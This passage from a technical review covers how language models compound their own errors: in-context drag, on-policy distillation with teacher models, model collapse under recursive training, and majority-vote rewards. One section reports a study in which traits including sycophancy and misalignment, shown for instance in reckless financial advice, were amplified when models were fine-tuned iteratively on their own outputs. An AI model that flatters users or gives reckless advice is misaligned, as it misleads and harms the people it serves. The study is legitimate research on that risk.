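None of these experiments compares a model's own real mistakes with equally misleading ones from another model, labeled the same way. Nam and colleagues expect a model's own mistakes to be worse, because the model was already inclined to make them. If so, experiments with random errors underestimate the problem.

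### In-context learning as a rival explanation

A model may become less accurate after a mistake even if it predicts text perfectly. Models can pick up a task or a pattern from the prompt without any change to their weights. This ability, called in-context learning, is why a few examples of a task often improve a model's answers. Sinha et al. and Cheng et al. both suggest that a model may pick up mistakes from its context in the same way.

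Suppose that half of all solutions in the training text come from careful writers, who get 1% of steps wrong, and half from careless writers, who get 30% wrong. After ten correct steps, the writer is probably careful, and the chance of an error in the next step is 1.9%. If one of the ten steps was wrong, the chance rises to 18%, and if three were wrong, it is 30%. A model that has learned these frequencies will make more mistakes after a flawed prefix because it correctly predicts that the writer would make more.

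Exposure bias, by contrast, would make the prediction itself worse. Several results fit in-context learning better. The harm grows with the number of mistakes, occurs with other writers' mistakes too, and also affects larger models, which are usually better at in-context learning. Nam and colleagues also found that confidence rises after planted answers, whereas one might expect an unfamiliar prefix to make a model less certain. None of this rules out exposure bias, since a model can be confidently wrong about something unfamiliar.

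*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) shows that the tendency doesn't depend on chat training. Armstrong asked 22 open-weight models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong fixed the first answer as yes or no, so that the two versions of a conversation differed in a single token, and measured how the second answer changed. All the models answered without thinking first.

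The first answer affected the second even in three base models, which had only been through pretraining. In every model, Armstrong removed at least 83% of the effect by blocking a single pattern of internal activity. Pretraining can therefore make a model's answers depend on its earlier ones. But pretraining combines teacher forcing with a particular collection of human text, and this experiment can't separate their effects.

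The same limitation applies to every experiment that plants mistakes in a finished model. Such an experiment can show that the model depends on the mistakes in its context, but not that teacher forcing caused the dependence, because all these models were trained with teacher forcing and there is no comparison model that wasn't. Teacher forcing and learned trust in the prefix may also overlap as explanations, since teacher forcing on mostly correct text could itself teach a model to trust its prefix. Qiu and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause with their retriever, which handled wrong passages better after training on its own mistakes. The equivalent test for a language model would be to train two copies on the same problems, one with reference prefixes and the other with prefixes it wrote itself, and then plant the same mistakes in both models' contexts.

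## Experiments in which a teacher model corrects the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, a student model trains on its own text, with a teacher model's next-token probabilities as the targets. The teacher is usually larger or better trained, and it stays fixed while the student learns. Training repeats the following cycle:

1. The student writes a complete answer to a problem.
2. The teacher reads the problem and the student's answer. At every position, it gives its own next-token probabilities, based on what the student has written up to that point. The teacher writes nothing itself, so one pass over the finished answer is enough.
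3. The training program adjusts the student to bring its probabilities at each position closer to the teacher's.
4. The updated student writes new answers.

Let cₜ stand for the problem plus the student's first t − 1 tokens, and let S and T be the next-token probabilities of the student and the teacher. The usual objective, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

L = E[ Σₜ KL( S(· | cₜ) ‖ T(· | cₜ) ) ]

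where E is the average over problems and over the answers the student writes to them. In words, the program adds up the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher at every position of the student's own text. Many programs estimate it from the one token yₜ that the student actually wrote, as log S(yₜ | cₜ) − log T(yₜ | cₜ). If the student gave 74 a probability of 30% and the teacher gives it 1%, the penalty is log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. If the teacher gives a token a higher probability than the student did, the penalty is negative and training makes the token more probable.

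Agarwal and colleagues described on-policy distillation in 2023, in a paper subtitled *Learning from Self-Generated Mistakes*. In 2025, the company Thinking Machines built on their work and replicated a finding by the developers of Alibaba's Qwen3 models that the method matched reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks with far less compute. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports a score of 70% on the AIME 2024 math competition with 1,800 hours of GPU time, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. The method has since become common. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Refined Distillation*, list Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2 and GLM-5 among the models trained with it.

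This setup resembles DAgger, with the teacher as the expert. DAgger's guarantee is strong only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

### The teacher has to continue the mistake too

Suppose the student writes this solution to the crate problem:

1. There are 6 crates of 14 bottles, and 9 bottles break.
2. 6 × 14 = 74.
3. 74 − 9 = 65.

The table shows what training might do at three positions, with invented probabilities.

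| Text so far ends in | Student's next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Training makes the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 14 = | 74 | 30% | 1% | Much less likely |
| 6 × 14 = 74. | 74, starting the subtraction | 98% | 80% | Slightly less likely |
| 74 − 9 = | 65 | 90% | 99% | Slightly more likely |

Training corrects the cause of the error at the first position, but at the last position it makes the student more consistent with the prefix. The added consistency does little harm if the student soon stops writing 74. The risk is greater when the teacher doesn't recognize the original mistake, or when most of the text comes after it. If a 1,000-token answer goes wrong at token 100, the teacher makes 900 of its predictions from a prefix that contains the error.

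In the middle row, the teacher could start correcting the student's text. Suppose it gives the remaining 20% of its probability to "Wait", the first word of a correction, and the student gives "Wait" only 2%. Jiang and colleagues identify two reasons why the student may learn little from this difference.

Reverse KL gives little weight to tokens the student rarely writes. In this example, forward KL, which uses the teacher's probabilities as weights, would push the student toward "Wait" almost four times as hard as reverse KL does. If the student gave "Wait" a probability of only 0.1%, forward KL would push 36 times as hard. But Jiang and colleagues warn that forcing a student toward text it would almost never write can make training unstable.

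The other reason is that the student's text is already finished. The teacher can favor "Wait" after 74, and again a few tokens later, but the text always goes on with the subtraction. The student therefore gets no targets for what should follow "Wait", such as "6 × 14 is 84".

Teacher models often favor a word that would change the direction of the student's reasoning, such as "But". In one example from *Pass the Baton* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the teacher gave "But" a probability of 74.4% at a point where the student's top choice was "So", at 50.6%. The researchers looked for positions where the teacher's top choice was such a word and none of the student's top five was. Early in training, about 80% of texts contained at least two of these positions, even though the teacher had already intervened at the first. The criterion doesn't check whether the student was wrong, so it may also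 pick out places where no correction was needed.

### Training only on problems the student fails

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, tested training that concentrates on a student's failures. From 8,000 math problems, they selected 1,034 that the student, Qwen3-1.7B, solved in at most 75% of attempts. They trained it on 904 of these, usually with Qwen3-4B as the teacher, and tested it mainly on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

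They compared eight configurations, which differed in ways such as the direction of the KL divergence and how much of the student was trainable. Accuracy fell in all eight, by up to 13 percentage points, while the divergence between student and teacher kept falling during training. If each configuration had been equally likely to help or harm, the chance of accuracy moving in the same direction in all eight would be 0.8%.

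The same training program raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on easier, grade-school math problems from 43.6% to 48.2%, measured on 1,319 test problems. A programming error therefore probably didn't cause the failures. But this result doesn't show that wrong prefixes caused them, because the student, the teacher and the difficulty of the problems all changed at once.

The size of the drop is very uncertain. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. Three runs of the same configuration with different random seeds changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points, and the untrained student scored from 40.0% to 46.7% on repeated tests. Two of the trained students did slightly better than the untrained one on AIME 2025. Most of the configurations were also tested on the same 30 problems, so the 0.8% figure overstates the evidence.

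Yang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's predictions on wrong prefixes reinforced the student's errors. But two of their eight configurations didn't use on-policy distillation. One used rewards without a teacher, and the other trained the student to imitate reference solutions. Accuracy fell by 11.7 points in the imitation run, even though it contained only correct prefixes. Training an already capable student on a few hundred hard problems may therefore lower its accuracy whether or not the prefixes are correct. The training settings may also have contributed, since the learning rate in the main runs was at least ten times that of Xu and colleagues, and each update used at most 4 answers instead of 128.

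In a side experiment with reworded problems, Yang and colleagues found that wordings that scored higher on agreement with the teacher tended to produce fewer correct answers (rank correlation −0.41). This is their clearest evidence that agreement with a teacher can diverge from accuracy. They didn't plant the same mistakes in the student's context before and after training, which would have tested their explanation directly.

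Distillation with models of the same sizes can also help. In *O²PD*, Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a Qwen3-4B teacher on an unfiltered set of problems, and average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 23.4% to 24.9%. Their student started much weaker, at 8% on AIME 2024, which fits the idea that the method works better when the student still has easy things to learn. This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wrong prefixes either.

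### How teachers do on student prefixes

The effect of a wrong prefix on the teacher is easier to measure. Researchers cut off a student's answer partway, let the teacher finish it and check the final result. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Meet Students Where They Are* for two pairs of models on five sets of competition problems. The table gives the teachers' average accuracy before and after the extra training described below.

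| Teacher | No student text | First 25% of the student's answer | First 50% | First 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.0% | 32.8% | 28.9% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-4B after extra training | 54.4% | 50.5% | 49.9% | 47.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 46.6% | 40.3% | 37.1% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B after extra training | 49.1% | 44.8% | 43.4% | 43.8% |

The student paired with Qwen3-4B solved 12.5% of the problems by itself. That average stays the same however much of its answer the student has already written, because continuing its own text is equivalent to sampling a full answer. Measured against this constant 12.5%, the teacher's lead shrank from 48.5 points with no student text to 9.9 points with 90% of the student's answer in place.

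These averages combine correct and incorrect answers, which Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) separated in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*. The teacher's accuracy fell markedly as it was given longer prefixes of incorrect student answers, but stayed about the same or rose with longer prefixes of correct ones. Problem difficulty may explain why the teacher was less accurate overall when given incorrect answers, but it is unlikely to explain why its accuracy fell as the prefixes got longer.

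Wang and colleagues used a copy of the student as the teacher and added a reference solution to its prompt. Even with the solution, the teacher became less able to correct a failed attempt. This looks like contextual drag in the teacher.

Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, found that a 32-billion-parameter teacher became less confident and less accurate as the text of a 1.5-billion-parameter student grew longer. Length alone doesn't account for the problem, since the teacher stayed much more confident on its own text. They also varied the maximum length of the answers used in training. The student scored 42.9% on AIME 2024 with a limit of 3,000 tokens, 45.8% with 9,000 and 43.3% with 39,000. The extra text eventually stopped helping, though the differences are small for a 30-problem test.

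A teacher's ability to correctly complete a student's partial answer only indirectly indicates how well it teaches. On-policy distillation trains the student on the teacher's next-token probabilities, and a teacher that can no longer reach a correct answer might still assign a low probability to the next bad step. Better evidence comes from experiments that change what the teacher sees, or how the training program uses its predictions, and then measure the student's performance.

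### Comparing the remedies

The table shows how much several remedies changed students' average accuracy compared with standard on-policy distillation. Each number is for a different student or pair of models. Only the two remedies that Xu and colleagues ran were tested on the same models and benchmarks, so the table can't be used to rank all of them.

| Remedy | Tested by | Change in accuracy (points) | Uses known answers or solutions |
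|---|---|---|---|
| Train on only the first 20% of each answer, with a different divergence | Zu and colleagues | +1.9, +4.8, +5.3 | No |
| Cut off wrong answers after 100 tokens, with a different divergence for right and wrong answers | Wang and colleagues | +2.1, +2.3, +2.7 | Yes |
| Have the teacher rewrite the answer | Jiang and colleagues | +1.6, +2.1 | No |
| Have the teacher rewrite the answer | Xu and colleagues | −10.0, −10.5 | No |
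| Let the teacher take over briefly | Xu and colleagues | +3.0, +5.7 | No |
| Train the teacher to finish the student's answers | Zhang and colleagues | +0.8, +3.0, +3.8 | Yes |
| Reward tokens that keep the teacher confident | Liu and colleagues | +1.6, +2.6 | No |

The simplest remedy is to leave the later part of the answer out of training, because the teacher is least reliable there. In the method of Zu and colleagues, the student still writes a whole answer, but only the first 20% counts in training. Training on only the last 20% gave worse results than training on the whole answer. Their method also changes the divergence used in training, and that change alone helped more than the cutoff did, so the cutoff explains only part of their gain. Xu and colleagues tested a cutoff alone, at 4,096 tokens, and it raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 41.2% to 45.5%.

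Wang and colleagues got worse results when they truncated correct answers as well as wrong ones. This suggests that text following a mistake causes the problem, and that text late in an answer is otherwise useful. However, their method requires knowing which answers are wrong, and truncation cannot show a student how to recover from its mistakes.

Jiang and colleagues have the teacher read the student's complete attempt and write an improved version. They then use prefixes from that version to train the student, so the student gets targets for the whole correction, including the text after the point where the original went wrong. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, this raised a 4-billion-parameter student's average on five math benchmarks from 35.8% to 37.9%.

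When Xu and colleagues ran the method with a different teacher and with students that had thinking switched off, it did far worse than standard on-policy distillation (30.7% against 41.2% for the larger student). They report that the solutions often showed visible signs of rewriting. They were testing a competitor to their own method, so their version may not have been the best possible. Still, the failure points to a real drawback of rewriting. The prefixes are no longer the student's own, which brings back some of the mismatch that on-policy training is meant to remove. Jiang and colleagues expect this mismatch to be small because the teacher starts from the student's attempt.

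Xu and colleagues' own method changes less of the text. The student writes until it reaches a point where the teacher would backtrack but the student wouldn't. The teacher then writes a word such as "But" and three short paragraphs, and the student continues from there. The teacher later takes over again to end the answer.

Before training anything, the researchers tried such interventions on 128 problems. When the teacher wrote just one word at each of these positions, the student's accuracy rose from 27.7% to 35.0%, although the teacher's words made up only 0.35% of the text. The student could apparently correct some of its mistakes but rarely started doing so on its own. Longer passages from the teacher helped more when they came earlier. Accuracy was 42.0% when the teacher stepped in at the earliest opportunities, and fell to 34.0% and then 29.5% as the researchers delayed it further.

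They also measured how much of the training benefit came from stopping early. Standard on-policy distillation brought the larger student to 41.2%. Ending each answer at the first such position, with no text from the teacher, gave 43.5%, and adding one teacher passage before ending it gave 46.3%, so more than half of the improvement came from the teacher's text. Allowing four takeovers instead of two lowered the result from 47.0% to 44.0%, perhaps because the text was then too far from what the student would write.

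Zhang and colleagues train the teacher to continue the student's text rather than edit it. They cut off the student's answers at random points, have the teacher finish them, and reward the teacher when the final answer is correct. The reward doesn't depend on agreeing with the student, so the teacher can abandon a bad argument. They then freeze the teacher and run standard on-policy distillation.

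As the earlier table shows, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 22.4% to 47.7% when it had to finish an answer that was 90% complete. Its accuracy without student text fell from 61.0% to 54.4%, yet it became a better teacher, and its student's accuracy rose from 31.5% to 35.3%. When the teacher was instead given the same amount of reinforcement learning on ordinary problems, without student prefixes, the student reached only 32.0%. For the DeepSeek pair, ordinary reinforcement learning provided 2.2 of the 3.0 points gained. Each result comes from a single training run, and Zhang and colleagues say that the smallest gain, 0.8 points with a third teacher, shouldn't count as an established improvement.

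DAgger's guarantee requires an expert that can recover from the learner's mistakes, and having a teacher model correct the student's own text is the remedy closest to that. The method needs problems with known answers, and nobody has shown that a teacher prepared for one student also works better for others.

Liu and colleagues try to steer the student away from text that the teacher can't handle. Where the student is uncertain, their program takes each of the student's most likely next tokens and computes how much probability the teacher would give to its own top choice for the token after it. Tokens that leave the teacher more confident get a bonus.

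The benefit depended on length, as one would expect if the method counteracts the teacher's decline. With a 3,000-token limit, the smaller student scored lower than under standard on-policy distillation on all three AIME tests. With a 39,000-token limit, it scored higher on all three, including by 4.9 points on AIME 2026.

But a teacher's confidence isn't evidence that the text is right. In the crate problem, the teacher gives 65 a probability close to 1 after "74 − 9 =", while many continuations might be plausible after a word like "Wait". The bonus could therefore favor continuing with the error. When Liu and colleagues made the bonus ten times as large, the student learned to repeat itself, which made its text easy for the teacher to predict, and its score on AIME 2024 fell from 46.7% to 37.1%.

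## Experiments that retrain models on their own output over generations

Unselected self-training, unlike on-policy distillation, has no teacher to evaluate the model's text. Researchers usually repeat it over several generations, training each model on text from the previous one. This can lead to a loss of diversity and quality, called model collapse.

### How variety disappears

The mechanism is easiest to see with a bell curve. A program draws 100 numbers from a curve with a variance of 1, computes their average and variance, and uses them to define a new curve. It then repeats the process with the new curve.

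The numbers in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true center of the curve, so the expected variance of 100 numbers around their average is 1% too small. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or 37%, of the original. A few series with unusually wide curves raise this average, and in half of all series the variance is below about 13%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) notes that biased estimates speed up collapse. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when estimating the variance removes the bias here and keeps the expected variance at its original value, but the variance in a typical series still shrinks to about 36%.

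The center also drifts in a random direction, because each average is slightly off and the error carries over to the next curve. After 100 rounds, the center is typically 0.8 original standard deviations from where it started. In the long run, the curve becomes a spike at a single value, typically as far from the true center as one number drawn from the original curve would be.

Sampling has the same effect on a model that chooses between words. Suppose a model solving the crate problem writes the correct answer, 84, in 70% of runs and 74 in the other 30%. A program collects 100 of its answers, and the next model reproduces the shares in that batch exactly. If the batch contains 66 correct answers, the next model is right 66% of the time, and the batch after that varies around 66%. Averaged over many series of models, accuracy stays at 70%. But once a batch contains only one of the two answers,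 no later model in that series produces the other. Eventually, 70% of the series write 84 every time and 30% write 74 every time.

When each round retrains a model on 100 of its own answers, the chance that two of its answers differ falls by an average of 1% of its value per round, from 42% at the start to about 15% after 100 rounds. Agreement across samples eventually reaches 100%, while average accuracy doesn't change. The average loss per round is 1/N for batches of N answers, so the same decline would take about a million rounds with a million answers per batch. Rare answers disappear much sooner. An answer that the model gives 1% of the time has a 37% chance of being absent from the first batch of 100.

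This calculation assumes that the model learns each question separately and copies its batch perfectly. Real models do neither, so experiments are needed to find out what else happens.

### Why keeping the old data limits the error

In the bell-curve example, each round discards the previous numbers, and the result changes if the program keeps them. Suppose the program is given the spread of the curve and estimates only its center. Let V be the expected squared error of an estimate from the real numbers alone. If every synthetic batch replaces the one before, each round adds another V, so the expected squared error after G generations is G × V.

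If the program instead adds each new batch to all the earlier ones, the second estimate is the average of two equally large batches, both centered on the first estimate. Averaging halves the new batch's random error, so it adds only V/4 to the expected squared error. The third batch makes up a third of the data and adds V/9. The total is V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds π²/6 times V, or about 1.645V.

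*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proves this bound for linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of others. The paper also reports an intermediate case, where the program discards the real data but draws a larger synthetic set each time. The table gives the squared error of the estimated center as a multiple of V.

| What the program trains on | Generation 10 | Generation 100 |
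|---|---|---|
| One new synthetic batch of constant size | 10 | 100 |
| One new synthetic batch, larger each time | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| The real data and all synthetic batches so far | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended the bound to a large family of standard statistical models, provided that the datasets are large. They point out that the share of real data is 1/G at generation G, or 1% at generation 100, so the protection doesn't depend on a high share of real data. Keeping the old data provides the protection because each new batch then moves the estimate less than the last. Neither proof covers large neural networks.

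*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, which seems to contradict the bound. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. In their proofs, Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it only for error that grows without limit, while other researchers also use it for a decline that levels off. Error that levels off at 64% above its starting level is collapse only under the broader definition.

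Developers' practice lies between replacing old data and accumulating it. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, looked at published accounts of how companies update their models, and think the most realistic assumption is that developers train on a subset of old and newly collected data. The new data include text from other companies' models. In their experiments, training this way taught models concepts missing from their own original data, but it could also make the models more alike on shared tasks.

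### What the early experiments measured

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the problem widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Among other tests, they repeatedly fine-tuned language models (trained existing models further) on generated text. The models got worse at predicting real text, though less so when the training data still included some of the original data. This test measured likelihood, the probability a model gives to real text, not whether the model's statements are true.

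Herel and Mikolov (2024), in *Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models*, kept training GPT-2 on its own output. The model got worse at predicting real text, as measured by likelihood, and eventually repeated itself, which shows a loss of diversity.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the training data each generation with adding to it, using small language models (9 to 125 million parameters). The original "real" data were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they were also synthetic but came from outside the loop. In each generation, the researchers sampled a new set of stories as large as the original and trained a fresh model from scratch. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models got steadily worse at predicting the original kind of story. Larger synthetic sets slowed this decline but didn't stop it, as the theory predicts. When all the stories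 were kept, later models predicted the original kind as well as the first model did, or better. *Collapse or Thrive* confirmed that replacing the data causes collapse in fine-tuned language models and two simpler kinds of model.

Likelihood combines quality and diversity in a single number, so it can't show which of the two a model has lost. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) measured them separately in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*. They trained a small model on 10,000 logic expressions that evaluate to true, such as "not ( True and False )". A program can check whether a new expression is also true, and can measure diversity by counting the edits needed to turn one expression into another.

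The share of true expressions dropped by about 20% in the first generation. It then rose, and when each model trained only on the previous one's output, all expressions were true by generation 6. Diversity kept falling, and by generation 39 the model produced only one expression. Adding fresh real data in each generation slowed the loss of diversity but didn't stop it.

Accuracy probably rose because Briesch and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely tokens more likely. Pure resampling, as in the crate example, wouldn't systematically raise it. If we treat true against false as one choice, a temperature of 0.8 raises the odds to the power 1/0.8, or 1.25, in every generation. Odds of 4 to 1 in favor of true become 5.7 to 1 after one generation and 69 to 1 after five, which is 99% true. If 80% of the first model's expressions had been false, the same arithmetic would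 have made 99% of them false after five generations. Briesch and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the calculation is a simplification because temperature acts on single tokens. But the explanation fits a result of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, whose models got worse faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.

### A test on larger models

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, measured accuracy, likelihood and diversity in the open 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models. In each of three rounds, a model generated a billion tokens and then trained on them, starting from its current weights. It generated text either without a prompt or by continuing the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real text.

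The smaller model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on how much real text it had started from. The larger model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Both also became worse at predicting their original training text. Filtering the smaller model's output by how predictable each text was didn't improve its scores.

A control experiment repeated one round with a billion tokens of real text to check whether the extra training had caused the decline. The smaller model's average score rose by at least 0.7 points. The larger model's changed by no more than 0.2 points, whereas it had fallen by 0.8 points after one round on the model's own text. These differences are small, but they suggest that the models' own text caused the decline.

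Loss of variety doesn't clearly explain this decline. Nakamura and colleagues measured diversity by how similar the generated texts were to one another and found no consistent relationship with benchmark scores. This measure is crude because average similarity can stay the same while rare facts disappear. They give more weight to text quality as an explanation. When GPT-4o judged whether real text or the models' text would make better training material, it chose the real text in 77% to 91% of cases in the first round and 83% to 98% by the third.

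The models therefore lost a little accuracy, which the crate calculation doesn't predict because it assumes perfect copying. A real model's text contains flaws that its training text lacked, and the next round of training copies some of these flaws and adds more. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the gains other researchers have reported from self-training probably came from prompts and filters that people designed.

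### Wrong answers that stay wrong

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, found a case where self-training worked without any filter. They trained a small transformer on two million correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. In each later round, a program generated 50,000 sums of numbers one digit longer, and the model answered them. The program added these answers to the training data alongside the original sums, without checking them. The model eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although its only training answers for numbers longer than 16 digits were its own.

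This was possible because a model that can add 16-digit numbers also gets most 17-digit sums right. Most of its new training examples are therefore correct, and they extend a procedure it already has.

However, when Lee and colleagues retested the model on the 19-digit sums it had answered incorrectly, its accuracy on them fell as training went on, so repetition entrenched the mistakes. Yet the model kept getting better at longer sums. It had apparently memorized its wrong answers as exceptions, without changing how it added other numbers.

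Without a filter, self-training also worked for copying and reversing strings of digits, but it failed for multiplication, finding paths through mazes, and sums written in the usual order. In the tasks where it failed, errors in one round's answers caused more errors in the next, which Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. After seven rounds, a model that had learned from products of numbers with up to five digits got only 13.7% of six-digit by six-digit products right.

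The researchers planted wrong answers in the training data for addition to find out how many would start an avalanche of errors. The model tolerated them up to a threshold, which was higher after 20 rounds than after 5. Answers that resembled the model's real mistakes, with digits missing or off by one near the end, did more harm than random numbers of the right length. This is plausibly because a model can learn a regular mistake as a rule and apply it to new sums, but has to memorize random mistakes one by one.

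Simple filters kept the errors from building up. For sums with digits in the usual order, discarding answers much shorter than the longest in their batch was enough, because the model's typical error was to leave out digits. With this filter, a model that had started with 10-digit sums was still more than 98% accurate at 70 digits. The filter doesn't use the correct answers, but it uses the researchers' knowledge that longer sums have longer answers. Keeping only answers on which several separately trained models agreed also helped in the harder tasks.

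### Whether traits grow stronger

A mistake in one sum is easy to isolate, but a general tendency could affect everything a model writes. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether such tendencies grow when models train on their predecessors' output. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.)

They used seven traits:

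- a mystical, effusive tone that they call bliss
- misalignment, shown for instance in reckless financial advice
- hopelessness
- superstitious optimism
- sycophancy
- pessimism about Nvidia's stock
- a cynical view of human nature

Roe and colleagues first trained a model on a small set of examples with one of these traits. In each later cycle, the latest model generated new examples for the next round of training. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if its score, in the fourth cycle or later, was at least 15 points higher than in the first model they trained.

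In one setting, the models answered requests for advice, and every cycle restarted from the original model, which had none of the traits. Most traits stayed the same or faded. Superstitious optimism grew with 24 starting examples and 30 or 40 generated ones per cycle, but with 26 starting examples it had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. None of ten repeats of one run in which it grew, with the same starting model and different random choices, reproduced the growth. For sycophancy, five of ten repeats did. With 250 or 1,000 generated examples per cycle, bliss stayed roughly constant. These results are consistent with sampling noise, which changes a trait more when batches are small.

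In the second setting, which was closer to pretraining, the models wrote free-form documents. Roe and colleagues tested only bliss, misalignment and pessimism about Nvidia, because the other traits made little sense in that format. They found amplification in 12 of 270 runs. In both settings, models whose traits grew usually became less coherent; for example, one that scored close to the maximum for superstition wrote mostly lucky emojis.

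Amplification was reliable only under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. In their main version, Roe and colleagues marked the latest model's answer as preferred and the original model's as rejected, to imitate users who like each new version better. In a variant, the rejected answers came from a model more recent than the original. Of the four traits they tested, superstition and bliss grew over a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became very short in some runs.

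When each DPO cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stopped growing. They kept growing only with both a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and that growth ended after the second cycle.

Restarting each cycle from the original model matters because the generated examples are then the only link between cycles. If the original model scores 20 for a trait, the first trained model scores 60, and each later round reproduces 90% of the difference in its examples, the next models score 56 and 52.4. The score can rise above 60 only if training exaggerates the trait in its examples. If the weights carry over instead, the model begins the next cycle at 60, and training pushes it further from the original model's answers, perhaps to 65 and then 70. DPO penalizes a model for moving too far from a reference model, but in these runs the reference was the model at the start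 of each cycle, so the penalty never pulled it back to the original.

This isn't quite unselected self-training, because the preference labels push in the same direction every time. The comparison is also limited because Roe and colleagues used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, and measured how models behave rather than whether their answers are correct.

### Whether collapse is inevitable without outside data

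*On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) models a process in which each generation trains on a mix of fresh real data and the previous model's output, where α is the share of real data. If α stays constant above zero and every generation fits its mix perfectly, the models converge to the real distribution, though with α at 1%, 37% of the original gap remains after 100 generations. If α is zero, each generation fits a finite sample of the previous one's output, and entropy falls, meaning the output becomes less varied. If α shrinks toward zero over time, random errors accumulate because there is too little real data to correct them.

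The result for α = 0 is sound for models that copy finite samples, but it describes a limit, not how soon collapse comes. OLMo-2 lost one or two points on benchmarks after three rounds with a billion tokens each, which is a real loss but far from making the model degenerate.

The result for a shrinking α also assumes that each round adds a random error of the same size. When data accumulate, the share of real data and the errors added by each new batch both shrink toward zero, and the total error stays below the π²/6 bound. Zenil's model also leaves out the starting weights of the model being trained. Roe and colleagues restarted each cycle from a pretrained model, which brought in information from outside the loop, and bliss persisted for at least 20 cycles without growing.

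Zenil also claims that a closed loop can't increase intelligence, because a model's own samples contain no new information about the world. This is right about facts the model doesn't know, such as who wrote a paper. But adding 100-digit numbers requires no new facts, only applying a known procedure to longer numbers, and Lee and colleagues' models learned to do this from their own unchecked answers. Their training also kept the original sums and included a supply of new problems, so the result doesn't refute the theorem about α = 0.

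On this evidence, unselected self-training mainly reduces variety, with some loss of accuracy because models copy imperfectly. It can make individual mistakes permanent, but nothing in the process favors wrong answers. None of these researchers planted mistakes in the retrained models' contexts, so it is unknown whether retraining also makes models more likely to stick to an error once they have written it. Models are likely to become consistently wrong across many answers when something pushes every round in the same wrong direction, as the preference labels did for traits. Sampling at a low temperature can do this without labels, because it strengthens whichever answer is already most likely.

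## Reinforcement learning that rewards agreement between a model's answers

A majority-vote reward trains a model to give the answer that most of its own samples give. Like sampling at a low temperature, it raises the probability of whichever answer is already most likely. Researchers use it to train on questions without known answers, because a model's most common answer is right more often, on average, than a single sample.

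### How the reward works

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, applied the reward to math problems. Each step of their training works as follows:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.
2. The training program extracts the final answer from each solution and finds the most common answer to each problem.
3. A solution gets a reward of 1 if it ends in that answer and 0 otherwise.
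4. The program updates the model once, making solutions with above-average rewards more probable and the rest less probable.

The updated model writes the next solutions, so the votes change along with the model.

Suppose 20 of the 32 solutions to the crate problem end in 65 and 12 end in 75. The average reward is 20/32, or 0.625. The solutions that end in 65 get a reward 0.375 above the average, and those that end in the correct answer, 75, get one 0.625 below it, so training makes the wrong solutions more probable and the correct ones less probable. If all 32 solutions agreed, every reward would equal the average, and the problem would have no further effect on the model.

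The reward depends only on the final answer, but the update applies to the whole text. A solution that contains the slip 74, corrects it and ends in 75 becomes less probable if the majority answer is 65, and more probable if it is 75. The majority answer therefore determines whether the reward encourages a model to correct its mistakes or to build on them.

### Sharpening

Suppose a model answers a question with A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%, and B is right. Suppose each round of training doubles the weight of the leading answer. After one round, the weights of A, B and C go from 50, 40 and 10 to 100, 40 and 10, so A's share rises to 100/150, or 67%, and B's falls to 27%.

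Suppose each question in a large set has the same three percentages. The leading answer is right on 70% of the questions, and the second answer is right on the other 30%. Average accuracy starts at 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 40%, or 47%.

| Rounds of training | Agreement (share of the leading answer) | Accuracy on the question where A is wrong | Average accuracy on the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 47% |
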